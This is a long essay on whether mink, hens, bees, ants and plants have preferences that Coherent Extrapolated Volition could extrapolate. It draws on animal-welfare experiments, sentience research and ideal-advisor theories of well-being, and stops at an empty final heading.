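*The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, the manuscript of the paper, describes four measures of how much the mink valued each compartment.

- *Total expenditure* is how much the animals paid for it over the six weeks.
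- *Reservation price* is the heaviest door they would push to reach it.
- *Elasticity of demand* is how quickly their visits fell off as the door got heavier. The researchers plotted visits against weight on logarithmic scales and took the slope of the line.
- *Consumer surplus*, which economists use to value goods such as parks, is the area under the curve that relates visits to price.

The pool ranked first on all four measures. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, which ranked second.

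The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 50% when the mink had no food and by about 34% when they could not reach the pool. It did not rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues call the responses to losing food and the pool indistinguishable, but they could easily have missed a real difference with only 14 animals and margins of error of 16 percentage points for food and 11 for the pool.

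The experiment gives strong evidence that these mink wanted to swim, and wanted it more than anything else on offer apart from food, which they did not have to work for. They wanted to swim even though breeders had kept their ancestors in captivity for more than 70 generations. The experiment is weaker evidence about mink on farms, since these animals knew about the pool before they lost it, and a mink that has never swum may not miss swimming. The rise in cortisol is also hard to interpret, because it accompanied a rise in activity, and the body releases cortisol to fuel activity as well as in distress.

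A work-for-access test also can't show what is good for an animal, since a rat will work for cocaine. It measures what the animal wants now, given the options it has encountered and what it understands about them. CEV starts from roughly the same point with a human. If someone drained the mink's pool overnight and put another behind a different door, the mink would presumably push the old door in the morning, but a helpful bystander who knew about the switch would open the new one.

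### Preferences that run in a circle

Economists usually expect a rational chooser's preferences to be *transitive*, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a hen prefers corn to peas, peas to oats and oats to corn, no ranking of the three foods fits her choices. An AI could not give her the food she likes best, because she would swap whichever one it picked for another.

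To test an animal for this, a researcher has to offer all three pairs, since a preference for corn over peas and for peas over oats doesn't establish what the hen would do with corn and oats. The researcher also has to offer each pair many times, because animals rarely choose the same thing every time, and keep the hen equally hungry throughout. Otherwise, the hen might switch from corn to oats because she had eaten enough corn, and look inconsistent when only her preference had changed. The mink experiment could not have detected a circular preference, because it gave each compartment a numerical value, and numbers always fall into an order. But its four measures of value all ranked the same compartment first, which would be surprising if the animals had chosen at random.

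Humans fail the test too, because their preferences can be circular. Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He says many experiments in behavioral economics have found circular preferences, and that researchers can produce them by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. A person might choose one flat over a second because it is cheaper, the second over a third because it is quieter, and the third over the first because it is closer to work.

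He thinks a person with circular preferences can still be helped. One could offer her all three pizza toppings at once and give her whichever she picked, or find out which she would enjoy most, perhaps by measuring her brain activity. One could also let her choose for herself and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous, or work out what she would ask for after someone explained that her preferences were circular. Refusing to deal with her because her preferences are inconsistent would not help.

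Three of these four remedies would work for a hen. We can't explain circular preferences to her, but we can offer her all three foods at once, measure how much she enjoys each, or let her choose and keep the poison away. So if a bird or mammal had circular preferences, that would not be a good reason to exclude it from a procedure that includes people who have them.

### How far up the list do mammals and birds get?

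The mink clearly had both tendencies and consistent patterns of choice, and much the same is true of hens and cows that work for what they want. It is harder to test whether anything feels good or bad to these animals, because we can observe only their behavior and physiology. But Moret cites wide agreement that vertebrates are sentient, and even Frey accepts that animals suffer.

Some experiments test more directly for feelings. Researchers trained pigs to press one lever repeatedly when given a drug that causes anxiety, and to alternate between two levers when not given it. The pigs then pressed the single lever when other things made them anxious. Rats trained on similar tasks have responded the same way to such a drug and to meeting a predator or losing a fight to a rival. The animals seem to recognize what these states have in common, and the most natural explanation is that the states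 feel alike. But a brain can also sort signals without any experience of them, since some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing and still guess correctly where an object is. The other evidence makes this less likely for pigs, whose brains and reactions to pain resemble ours.

Rats also seem to have desires guided by beliefs. Psychologists teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make it ill after it eats that food away from the lever. When they return the rat to the lever, which now delivers no food, it presses less than before. Habit alone would have kept it pressing, so the rat seems to combine what it knows about the lever with what it now thinks of the food. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that links between actions and outcomes can explain this kind of behavior, and can also capture how people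 decide by consulting their beliefs and desires. If they are right, both the rat's wants and many of ours may be simpler than the word "belief" suggests.

The evidence for birds is more uneven. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away from them twice as fast as they approached and came towards them if they backed off. A chick that understood this would have walked away from the bowl. His chicks kept chasing it, as if they had only a tendency to run towards food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who defend the study of animal minds, replied that chasing the bowl still got the chicks to the food about 30% of the time, so the chicks might reasonably have believed that chasing worked. Crows and jays do better, and several experiments suggest that they plan for the future. Hens may not share the abilities of crows, though, and a young chick may not show everything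 that a hen can do.

Nobody has shown that any of these animals can assess a desire and decide whether to keep it. Chickens will sometimes pass up a little food now for more food later, but this requires only that one desire be stronger than another, not that the chicken wish she had different desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't gives the AI some guidance about which of his desires to extrapolate, but a hen gives it none, so someone else would have to choose among hers.

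## Do insects and plants have preferences?

Mammals and birds have brains that share much with ours, so when a mink works hard to reach water, we can reasonably suppose that she feels something about getting there. Insects have far smaller brains with a different layout, and plants have none. Yet bees weigh options, and plants grow towards what they need. If such behaviour were enough for a preference, CEV's base might have to include nearly everything alive.

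### Hot feeders and sweet feeders

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace et al., 2022) tested whether bees will put up with heat to get better food. The researchers let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders of sugar water. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Pink squares marked one pair and yellow squares the other, so a bee could learn which color meant sweeter food. Each bee first foraged with all the feeders at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, the researchers heated the two constant 40% feeders to 55 °C, which is hot enough to injure a bee, and let her forage again.

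When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating two of them cut the share of feeding at those two from 50% to 30%. So the bees disliked the heat, at least in the sense that they avoided it. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees fed from the hot ones.

The bees also seem to have planned where to land. A bee cannot tell how strong an unscented sugar solution is until she tastes it. On their first trip into the arena, bees landed on a feeder and left without feeding an average of 2.45 times, compared with 1.09 times on their last trip. By then, they were apparently choosing feeders by color or position instead of sampling each one.

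This is clearly a consistent pattern of choice. It also looks something like a desire guided by beliefs, since a bee who flies to the pink squares is acting on what she learned there. The evidence is weaker than for the rats that pressed less for a food that had made them ill, because the bumblebees only had to remember what they had experienced at each color.

A bee might make all these choices without feeling anything. In *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023) gave bumblebees a choice between slippery artificial flowers that were hard to handle and easier ones with weaker nectar. The bees chose whichever gave them more net energy per minute. Natural selection could have given bees a rule for maximizing this rate and another that makes them less likely to choose a hot feeder. A bee that followed both rules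 would behave much like the ones in the heated arena, even if she felt no pleasure from the sugar or pain from the heat.

### The argument over bee number 40

Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda, of Newcastle University, doubt that the heat experiment showed even the behavior. A bee with a fixed liking for sugar and a fixed dislike of heat could subtract one from the other, and very simple organisms can do the same. It would be more interesting if the effect of heat depended on what else was available, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Gibbons and colleagues reported one: as the alternative feeders got sweeter, bees abandoned the 40% feeders faster if those feeders were hot.

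In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Read and Nityananda re-analyzed the data and found no support for this conclusion. Their model showed no interaction when they included all 41 bees, and leaving out just bee 40 changed their results. They also objected that the original team had excluded some bees from the main analysis.

The original team answered in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026). They had excluded nine bees that showed no preference for the sweeter feeders even when every feeder was cool, because a bee that has not learned which feeder is sweeter cannot trade sweetness against heat. They also said that their critics had tested the wrong model. The team's own model allowed each bee to react differently to heat, and the interaction appeared with or without bee number 40 and with or without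 the nine excluded bees. While checking, they found that if there were no real interaction, chance would produce a result at least this strong 3.3% of the time, not 3.9% as they had published.

Read and Nityananda (2026), in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception in bees*, still disagree with the original team. The team seems right that a model should allow for differences between bees, because the data show that some minded the heat far more than others. But all the team's p-values fall between 3.3% and 4.1%, just under the conventional 5% threshold, and a new experiment with more bees would settle more than further modeling.

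The interaction may also matter less than both sides suggest. It would rule out simple subtraction, but a device without feelings can multiply as easily as subtract. Nobody disputes that bees generally prefer stronger sugar and avoid dangerous heat, which is all that the weaker senses of preference require.

The bees' use of memory may be more revealing. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers trained bees with hot and cool feeders, then replaced everything with plain water at room temperature. The bees still favored the feeders they had favored before, even without sugar or heat to guide them. Their choices from memory did not differ significantly from those they made with the heat and sugar present, but with only ten bees, the test would miss all but a very large difference.

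### Honeybees that choose in a circle

A few honeybees seem to have circular preferences. Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, gave 15 bees a series of choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but preferred D to A.

This could happen if a bee compares flowers one feature at a time. Suppose there are four flowers, A to D, each a little deeper than the last and holding a little more sugar water. A bee who ignores small differences in volume will choose the shallower of any two neighbors, so she takes A over B, B over C and C over D. But D holds much more than A, a difference too large for her to ignore, so she takes D over A. She follows the same rule throughout and never gives any flower an overall score.

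The choices of the other 12 bees fitted this explanation and the usual one, in which a bee gives each flower a fixed value and takes the higher, equally well. So the experiment shows that some bees sometimes choose in circles, but it does not show how most bees choose. Three is also a small number, and a bee who hardly cares which of two flowers she gets may produce a circle by accident. Choosing in circles is not necessarily a mistake, either. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) describes a theoretical study in which reversing a preference is sometimes the best policy, because the options may change later.

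The circles bear on whether bees feel anything, because one argument for animal feelings assumes that animals score everything on one scale. Michel Cabanac and his colleagues made thirsty rats go through a cold tunnel to reach a sweet drink. The rats drank more as the tunnel got warmer and as the drink got sweeter, and the increases were smooth enough that the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at an untried combination. Cabanac concluded that the rats compared cold and sweetness on one scale, by how bad or good each felt.

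If a bee compared flowers by a fixed amount of pleasure that she expected from each, her preferences could not be circular. The circular preferences of those three bees are therefore slight evidence against a common currency. They are not strong evidence against the bees having feelings, since people also make circular choices, and a flower might please a bee more or less depending on what is next to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) points out that Cabanac's theory explains how an animal could choose by comparing values, but does not establish that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

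### How would anyone tell whether an insect feels?

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has done much to set the standards of evidence in this field. He and others look for *markers* of sentience, which are features of the brain or behavior that make feeling more likely. Because no single marker is decisive, researchers test for as many as they can, see which ones tend to occur together, and revise the list as they learn more about how each one works.

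Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, list the findings so far in ants, bees and wasps. These insects detect harmful heat, and their brains have regions that combine information from several senses. They weigh harm against reward, groom burned body parts, and learn flexibly from events that appear painful. Vorjans et al. say the evidence still has serious gaps.

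Their own experiment tested how ants behave after an injury. A reflex should end quickly, so a change in behavior that lasts for days is more suggestive of pain. They cut off one foot of some black garden ants, burned one foot of others, and handled a third group without injuring them. They then put the ants on a plate that slowly got hotter. Four days after the injury, the ants missing a foot sped up at 36 °C, while the uninjured ants did not speed up until 38 °C. The burned ants became more active at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants, but did not walk faster until 40 °C.

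In a separate test, healthy ants avoided an area at 38 °C and slightly preferred one at 32 °C to room temperature, so ants seem to be sensitive to small differences in temperature. The injured ants' lasting sensitivity resembles the tenderness of a person's skin around a wound, but work on fruit flies suggests how it could arise without pain. When a fly loses a leg, some of the nerve cells that normally hold back its escape response die, and the fly then flees from warmth that it used to tolerate. The same thing would happen in a fly that felt pain, so lasting sensitivity alone cannot show whether an insect feels pain.

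Trade-offs face a similar difficulty, because the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells, makes them too. If researchers put a band of harmful copper solution between the worm and a smell that usually means food, it is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, the copper is weaker or it is hungry. According to Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, some nerve cells respond to the smell and move the worm forward, others respond to the harmful substance and move it back, and the worm follows the stronger signal. Three cells are sometimes enough for this. The worm does not seem to represent the food, the danger or itself.

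Brown and Birch think that whether a trade-off is evidence of feeling depends on how the animal makes it. A trade-off is better evidence if the animal draws on several senses and on memory, represents things in the world around it, and evaluates them together. The bumblebees meet some of these conditions, since they associated sugar and heat with colors and places. So do hermit crabs, which will abandon their shells to escape an electric shock but tolerate a stronger shock if the shell is a good one or they can smell a predator. The worm meets none of them. Brown and Birch consider trade-offs in bees and crabs some evidence of sentience, though far from conclusive.

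They also list several ways a bee could produce the same behavior. She might remember the pain of the heat and the pleasure of the sugar, and follow whichever memory was stronger. She might fly to the pink feeder out of a habit she formed because sugar had felt good there. Or a chemical signal in her brain might have formed the habit without her feeling anything. Only the first two explanations involve sentience.

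Experiments may help distinguish an insect that feels pain from one that only follows a fixed rule. Present pain tends to hold our attention more than remembered pain does. If bees are like us in this way, it might take more sugar to keep a bee on a hot feeder than to get a bee that only remembers the heat to land there. This difference would not prove that bees feel pain, but a creature that only followed a fixed rule would have no obvious reason to show it.

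In a commentary on Birch's criteria, the neurobiologist Brembs objects to the whole method. When a male fruit fly courts a female, a gradual rise in dopamine, a chemical messenger, suppresses the nerve cells that detect threats. Brembs thinks the fly has only become worse at noticing danger, though from outside it seems to decide that mating is worth the risk. He worries that as biologists find more mechanisms of this kind, every behavioral marker will lose its value as evidence.

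He is right that a fly that has stopped detecting a threat is not weighing it against anything. But it does not follow that finding any mechanism would weaken the case for feeling. Human decisions also have causes in the brain, and finding them would not show that people never felt pain. The mechanism counted against feeling in the worm because three cells could produce the behavior without representing anything. A detailed account of how a bee remembers and compares feeders might make feeling seem more likely.

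Researchers therefore disagree about how to describe the evidence, even where they agree on what it is. In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They found strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but claimed only "a realistic possibility of conscious experience" for the other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects (Quanta Magazine, *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare*, 2024). They added that where this possibility exists, "it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting that animal" (quoted in Scientific American).

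More than 280 researchers signed the declaration at first, and the number later reached 480. The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* objects that overstating the evidence could hold back the search for better tests. The objection has some force, because signatures are not evidence, and readers may think consciousness is as well supported in bees as in mammals. But the declaration is modest about insects, calling their consciousness only a "realistic possibility". Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, reviewed research on emotion, attention, sleep and the distinction between self and other. They too say there is no formal certainty that insects are conscious, and add that scientists have not agreed on what produces consciousness even in humans.

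### Does a preference count if nobody feels it?

If bees turn out to feel nothing, they will still prefer strong sugar to weak. It is easier to consider whether such a preference should count in a creature whose lack of feeling is the only reason to discount it. Philosophers have imagined such a creature, the philosophical Vulcan, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. It is conscious and intelligent, but nothing feels good or bad to it. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024), a blog post on Birch's ideas, Birch accepts that a Vulcan would probably prefer some outcomes to others and reason about how to bring them about.

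The definition of CEV does not exclude Vulcans, beings that have preferences but no emotions. In Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who wants a diamond, he does not require that Fred enjoy having it. A human born without emotions would be included in the extrapolation base like everyone else. Unlike hens, Vulcans could also refuse to cooperate with an AI project that ignored them.

There is a good argument for counting what insects and plants want, even if they feel nothing. Suppose a man asks his daughter to burn his letters after he dies, and she promises to do it. He will never feel anything about whether she does, yet most people think she has some reason to keep her promise. If satisfying a wish mattered only because of the feeling it brings, she could lie to him, keep the letters and do nothing wrong. So at least some wishes seem to matter apart from the feelings their fulfillment brings.

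But the man has feelings, even if he will have none about the letters. One can argue that his wish matters because he does, and he matters because his life can go well or badly for him. On this view, a chess program's preference for winning gives nobody a reason to let it win, since switching it off mid-game neither deprives it of enjoyment nor spares it suffering. Birch regards sentience as fundamentally important to ethics, and the philosopher DeGrazia defends the same view.

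The Vulcan remains a hard case. If it had spent years planning to see the moons of Saturn and someone locked it in a cellar, it would be strange to say that this was no worse than switching off the chess program. The difference seems to be that the Vulcan is conscious, understands its plan and has decided that the plan is worth pursuing. None of this is true of an unfeeling bee, so even someone who would include Vulcans in CEV could consistently leave such a bee out.

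Insects therefore do have preferences in the sense that they choose consistently, and bees choose partly from memory. For CEV, much depends on whether there is any feeling behind these choices, which nobody knows. The possibility is serious enough that an AI ought to avoid hurting insects needlessly, but it can protect a bee from harm without including the bee among those whose volition is extrapolated.

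### What a plant could want

Plants clearly have tendencies. A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light, and roots branch more where the soil is rich. If a gardener divides a pea plant's roots between two pots and fertilizes only one, more new roots will usually grow in that pot. One could call this a choice, since the plant had two options and grew more in the better one. If it did so reliably, its choices would even be consistent.

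But choice in this sense does not require a nervous system. A slime mold, which is a single cell, creeps towards food and away from bright light. Bacteria swim towards some chemicals and away from others. Read and Nityananda used a microbe as their example of how evolution can hard-wire a trade-off without anything inside the organism representing the food or the danger. Even these critics accept that the bumblebees differ from the microbe in this respect, because the bees acted on a learned link between a color and a reward. A plant can grow towards nutrients touching its roots without such a link.

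Some botanists think plants may be sentient even though they lack nerve cells. They point out that when a caterpillar bites one leaf, electrical signals can travel to others, which then strengthen their chemical defenses. The plant responds as a whole to damage in one place, much as an animal does. These botanists also argue that anyone who requires nerve cells for sentience is assuming that all minds must work like ours.

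Critics reply that an organism can detect damage and respond to it without feeling anything. *Honeybee Sentience* (2025), a review of the evidence on bees, likewise says that even jellyfish, which have no central nervous system, respond to harmful stimuli, but that sentience also requires conscious processing. By this standard, a warning signal that passes from leaf to leaf is not evidence that a plant feels pain.

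Defenders of plant sentience are right that a lack of nerve cells does not prove a lack of feeling, because nobody knows enough about how brains produce consciousness to say that nothing else could. But this only shows that plant sentience is possible, which is also true of sentience in a great many other things. For bees, there is also some positive evidence, because they learn arbitrary signs and compare options they cannot currently sense. The behavior of a growing root or a wounded leaf can be explained without such abilities, so it gives little reason to think that plants feel anything.

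A plant could still matter because things can be good or bad for it even if it feels nothing. Drought is bad for an oak, for example, and rain is good for it. People who hold that every living thing matters morally, a view called *biocentrism*, often start from this thought. They say that each organism has a good of its own because its parts work together to keep it alive, and that we can help or harm it whether or not it cares. Related ideas are much older than modern environmental ethics. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026) notes that the Jain principle of *ahimsa*, or non-violence, covers all living beings, and that some approaches to animal welfare judge how well an organism is functioning instead of how it feels.

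One objection is that machines would also have a good of their own. A thermostat's parts work together to keep a room at 20 degrees, and oil helps a car run just as rain helps an oak grow. If the oak's functioning gives us a reason to water it, the car's functioning should give us a reason to change its oil, even if nobody will ever drive it again.

A biocentrist can answer that a thermostat's goal belongs to the people who installed it. If they turn the dial to 15, it is then supposed to maintain 15, and it would be odd to say they had harmed it. Nobody set an oak's goals. Its roots draw up water because roots that did so helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, and they would draw it up even if humans had no use for oaks. This explains why oil is good for the car's owner while rain is good for the oak.

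It is a good answer, but it has some awkward cases. Growers have bred seedless grapes for people who dislike seeds, so part of how these vines function serves someone else's purpose. Engineers can also let computer programs compete and copy the winners, and a program with that history would have goals that nobody chose for it. More importantly, natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, even when it harms the organism. Many plants flower once, use up their reserves making seeds, and die. Their evolutionary history explains how they work, but it is hard to see why it should give anyone a reason to care whether they keep working.

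Even someone who cares about the oak for its own sake cannot include its volition in CEV, because an oak has no beliefs to correct and no wants to start from. The AI could calculate, as a botanist could, how much water and light would keep the oak healthy, but this would describe what the oak needs rather than what it wants. Someone else would still have to decide how much those needs should count against other considerations.

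## Can an animal's wishes be extrapolated?

A hen, unlike an oak, already wants things, so an AI could start from those wants. But CEV's extrapolation of a human also relies on his opinions about his own wants. For example, Fred believes that hatred is no reason to kill, which allows the AI to leave his hatred out of the extrapolation. As far as anyone knows, a hen has no such opinions. If she pecks a weaker hen away from the food, the AI will find no wish in her either to be gentler or to stay as she is.

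In a LessWrong discussion, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, people tried to describe the CEV of a dog and of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. One reader argued that the question makes no sense because neither animal has any wish about how to be extrapolated. The reader compared it to asking for the GDP per capita of the Klein four-group, a mathematical object that has no economy. Another commenter argued that human values need extrapolating because they grow and change, while a worm's goals hardly change at all. Extrapolating the worm's goals would therefore be easy, but would only produce what the worm already wants.

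Many animals cannot reflect on their values, but Moret doesn't think this matters, because no human can work out their own extrapolated volition either. In both cases, an improved model of the individual's mind would do the reflecting. He argues that if this is possible for human minds, it is probably possible for simpler ones.

This is a good answer to the objection that an animal must do the reflecting herself. It is less convincing about the missing wishes, because the procedure starts from them, and the AI cannot add them the way it could improve her memory. Fred cannot foresee what he would want after fifty more years of growing up, but he already hopes to be less hateful by then, and the AI can use that hope to choose among the many people he might become. If the AI gives the hen a wish to be gentler, that wish has to come from somewhere other than the hen.

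Still, the reader who called it a wrong question went too far. Most people have no opinion on many of the choices the AI would have to make in extrapolating them, such as how many years of thought to allow, yet nobody concludes that they have no volition. The AI could use a default for those people, and for the hen it could count all her desires as they stand. That works as long as her mind stays roughly as it is. Once the AI adds abilities, it also has to decide which new desires come with them, and a rule to count every desire doesn't help it decide.

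### What would a baby grow into?

Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with babies, who might never become adults if the AI extrapolated each one alone. He thought infants, like people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, might lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued". An AI that took individualism too literally might therefore turn a baby into a "super-infant", with vastly greater powers and no adult concerns.

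This seemed to him like taking philosophy too far, though he did not claim to know it would be wrong. A civilization of the thirty-second century, used to far stranger minds, might see no harm in it. Alternatively, humanity might agree on a range of acceptable starting points and require every mind outside the range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old has to grow up before making certain decisions.

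The AI can extrapolate a baby into an adult, even though she did not choose that path, because her parents and nearly everyone else want her to grow up. A hen has no comparable path. A chick's normal development ends with an adult hen, so it gives the AI no guide for extrapolating her further. Humans could decide what she should become, but the result would then depend largely on their wishes for hens, which is close to including her only indirectly.

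The AI could also produce a super-hen, which wants what hens want and is very good at getting it. This is less troubling than the super-infant, because the baby would lose the adult life she was going to have, whereas the hen was never going to become anything else. A super-hen might have a view on how much of the world's land should be used to grow grain, but it would have nothing to contribute on most of the questions that CEV is supposed to settle.

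### One hen, three procedures

Imagine a hen in a wire cage with two doors. Each morning, she goes through the left door into a small bare pen, where she finds grain. The right door leads to a roofed run with a tray of loose earth and two other hens. She has never gone through it because the hum of a fan behind it frightens her. Today, the farmer has put the grain in the run. A vet could also vaccinate her against a disease that is spreading.

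Suppose the AI corrects only the hen's information. It cannot tell her that the fan is harmless, so it has to give the modeled hen memories of walking past the fan and finding grain on the other side. The corrected hen wants the right door. There is little spread, because a hungry hen who knows where the grain is will predictably go to it. There is only a little muddle if the fan's hum still makes her hesitate halfway.

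Distance is harder to judge. If it depends on explaining the result to the hen, even "the grain is on the right" is at a long distance, because she can't understand any explanation, although the steps that led to that result are firm. For animals, a demonstration could replace the explanation. If someone switches off the fan and shows her the grain, she will probably go in, so by this standard the distance is short. The vaccine is different, because correcting her beliefs about the needle would not make her want it unless she could also understand disease.

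Suppose instead that the AI gives its model of the hen a far larger brain, a language and a thousand years to think. Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" cover extra neurons, but he has in mind straightforward enlargements of what a mind already does, and a hen has no language to enlarge. The enlarged hen would understand the vaccine and would probably ask for it. She might also want to abolish cages, lose interest in earth, or study mathematics. The distance is as long as it could be. The spread is also enormous, because what she wants could depend on whether the designers gave her language before they extended her memory, raised her among humans or among other enlarged hens, and kept her fear of strange noises. Muddle might be low, since a clever mind can notice and remove its contradictions, but the resulting wishes might not be the hen's.

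A third approach leaves her mind unchanged. The AI uses its own knowledge to predict how she would feel in each life it could arrange for her, and looks for the one that best suits her likes and aversions. It would put her in the run with the grain, the earth and whichever hens she gets on with. It would also have her vaccinated, because weeks of illness would be much worse for her than a moment's fright. The spread is small except about her companions, since nobody can be sure which hens she will get on with. There is some muddle if she likes the earth but dreads the run, and the AI would have to estimate which feeling matters more to her over time. The distance is short in that every step is a prediction about the hen as she is, although she would never understand why she had been vaccinated.

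*Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosophical paper on human lives, supports this approach. It holds that how someone feels about a life while leading it determines how good it is for them, and how they would have felt had they never led it is irrelevant. If so, the AI should consider how the hen feels in the run, not what a brilliant hen would think of it.

Under this approach, an AI could also make the hen content by altering her brain until she liked the cage. A participant in the LessWrong discussion designed a utopia for dogs in which humans would remove the desire for dominance from the dogs' minds. The participant admitted that this ignored what dogs want, which is to be top dog and to gorge on raw meat, but thought they probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Another reader answered that not complaining afterwards is different from willingly choosing. To close this loophole,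 the AI has to judge every life by what the hen likes now.

### Too little or too much

Extrapolation procedures that change the hen little would give the AI her preferences about food, safety and company. But CEV exists largely to answer bigger questions, such as what should govern the world after the first AI, and correcting a hen's beliefs about grain gives her no view on that. Including her would mostly add attention to her welfare, which an AI could provide without extrapolating her. A hen made brilliant would have views on everything, but they may come more from her designers than from the original hen.

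To check whether the brilliant hen's wishes come from the hen or from the method used to extrapolate them, the designers could use the same method on a duck, and then use several different methods on the hen. If the brilliant duck and the brilliant hen wanted the same constitution, the method would probably be the reason, since nothing in a duck or a hen bears on constitutions. If the hen's preferred constitution changed with every method, that preference would not come from her either. All these minds might well agree in wanting to avoid pain, and that wish could come from the animals themselves, but the AI would already have found it in the ordinary hen.

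The AI could enhance the hen in small steps and stop partway, perhaps lengthening her memory by a day and then improving her planning a little. Fred's education also consists of small steps, but he can want to take the next one, whereas the hen cannot want a better memory. A later, smarter version of her could approve of the steps the AI took, but if it had taken different steps, the resulting hen could approve of those too, so her approval doesn't show that the AI chose the right ones.

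Suppose the brilliant hen advises that the ordinary one should hear more Bach. Connie Rosati, an American philosopher, holds that something can be good for a person in itself only if that person is capable of caring about it. On that view, Bach is not good in itself for a hen who cannot care about his music. Sarch (2010) examined five of Rosati's arguments for this view and found that none of them works. But even if he is right, and a creature can benefit from what it could never care about, the fact that Bach was in the hen's interests would not mean that she wanted to hear it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind tying a person's good to her desires, which is that the goals by which we judge her life must not be completely alien to her own. The brilliant hen's goals could easily be that alien to the ordinary hen's.

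### Do humans escape the problem?

Before anyone proposed CEV, many philosophers held that what is good for a person is what he would want if he were fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must have some connection with what moves him. The other is that what moves him is a better guide to his good when he knows the facts.

Theories that define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed need one refinement. A man who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton therefore identified a person's good with what his informed self would want his actual self to want, in his actual situation. Murphy (1999) notes that this appeal to desires about desires sets Railton apart from others who hold such theories. Rosati (1995)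 calls them all "Ideal Advisor" theories, and says they try to lift us out of our limited perspectives into a bird's-eye view of all the lives we might lead. The same refinement would help with a hen who likes scratching about for grain. If she knew where every grain lay, she would have no reason to search, but she could still advise leaving some for her uninformed self to find.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. He argued that a person's informed selves would differ depending on when in his life the process began, and would give conflicting advice. He also thought that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The informed self might have to live each life in turn, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a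 life can be very unlike living it, and the process might drive him mad. If he stayed sane, he might see his ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that this self would be better off dead.

crazy88, a LessWrong contributor, and a co-author asked whether these objections also defeat CEV. They point out that Sobel's targets try to define what is good for a person, whereas CEV only has to estimate it well enough. They suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. No version would then have to live every life or lose its memory. They concede that the parliament might still think the actual person better off dead, and that if most of the possible paths led to madness, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The same difficulty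 would be much worse for a hen. Someone would have to choose among all the brilliant hens that designers could make, and the actual hen offers almost no guidance on which of them should sit.

A reader commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposed a remedy for the advice to die. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so an informed self would see ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with his own. The AI could remove this bias and give him an accurate model of how the actual person experiences things. He would then see that a modest improvement would bring that person great joy. The reader added that an extrapolated self should judge possible futures by the person's present values, since otherwise a version addicted to heroin would recommend heroin. This remedy would also work for the hen, but the brilliant hen would then be judging the ordinary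 hen's life by the ordinary hen's likes, which the AI can do without her.

Rosati's deeper objection is that a fully informed self lacks authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although those motives may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers by treating the ideals as part of the person's motivation. Yudkowsky does much the same when he extrapolates Fred's wish to be a better person. *On the limits of idealized values* is more skeptical, and argues that hypothetical selves can't tell anyone what to value "unless you choose to let them".

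Humans can choose to let changed versions of themselves decide for them. A woman might decide that if ten more years of study would change her mind about prisons, she wants the changed opinion to count. Her decision gives that version of her an authority that no version of a hen could have. But few people have considered handing decisions to versions of themselves that they would not recognize, so the AI would have to guess whether most of humanity would agree to it. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He expects that different versions of Fred, each educated for years, would design different AIs, and he doubts that today's Fred would recognize any of them. He also accepts that the designers' choice of a starting definition could determine the final outcome. The result of extrapolating a human that far therefore also depends on the method.

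Fred can guide more of his own extrapolation than the hen can before the method has to determine the rest. He has ideals, and can learn, argue and decide whom to trust. Some of his present wishes also apply to a future he can't imagine. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never seen such a machine. The hen's wishes also apply to such a future, but to much less of it. Her dislike of pain applies to anything the AI might do to her, however advanced, but as far as we know she has no attitude to what it does to hens on other planets.

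### Making the animal cleverer

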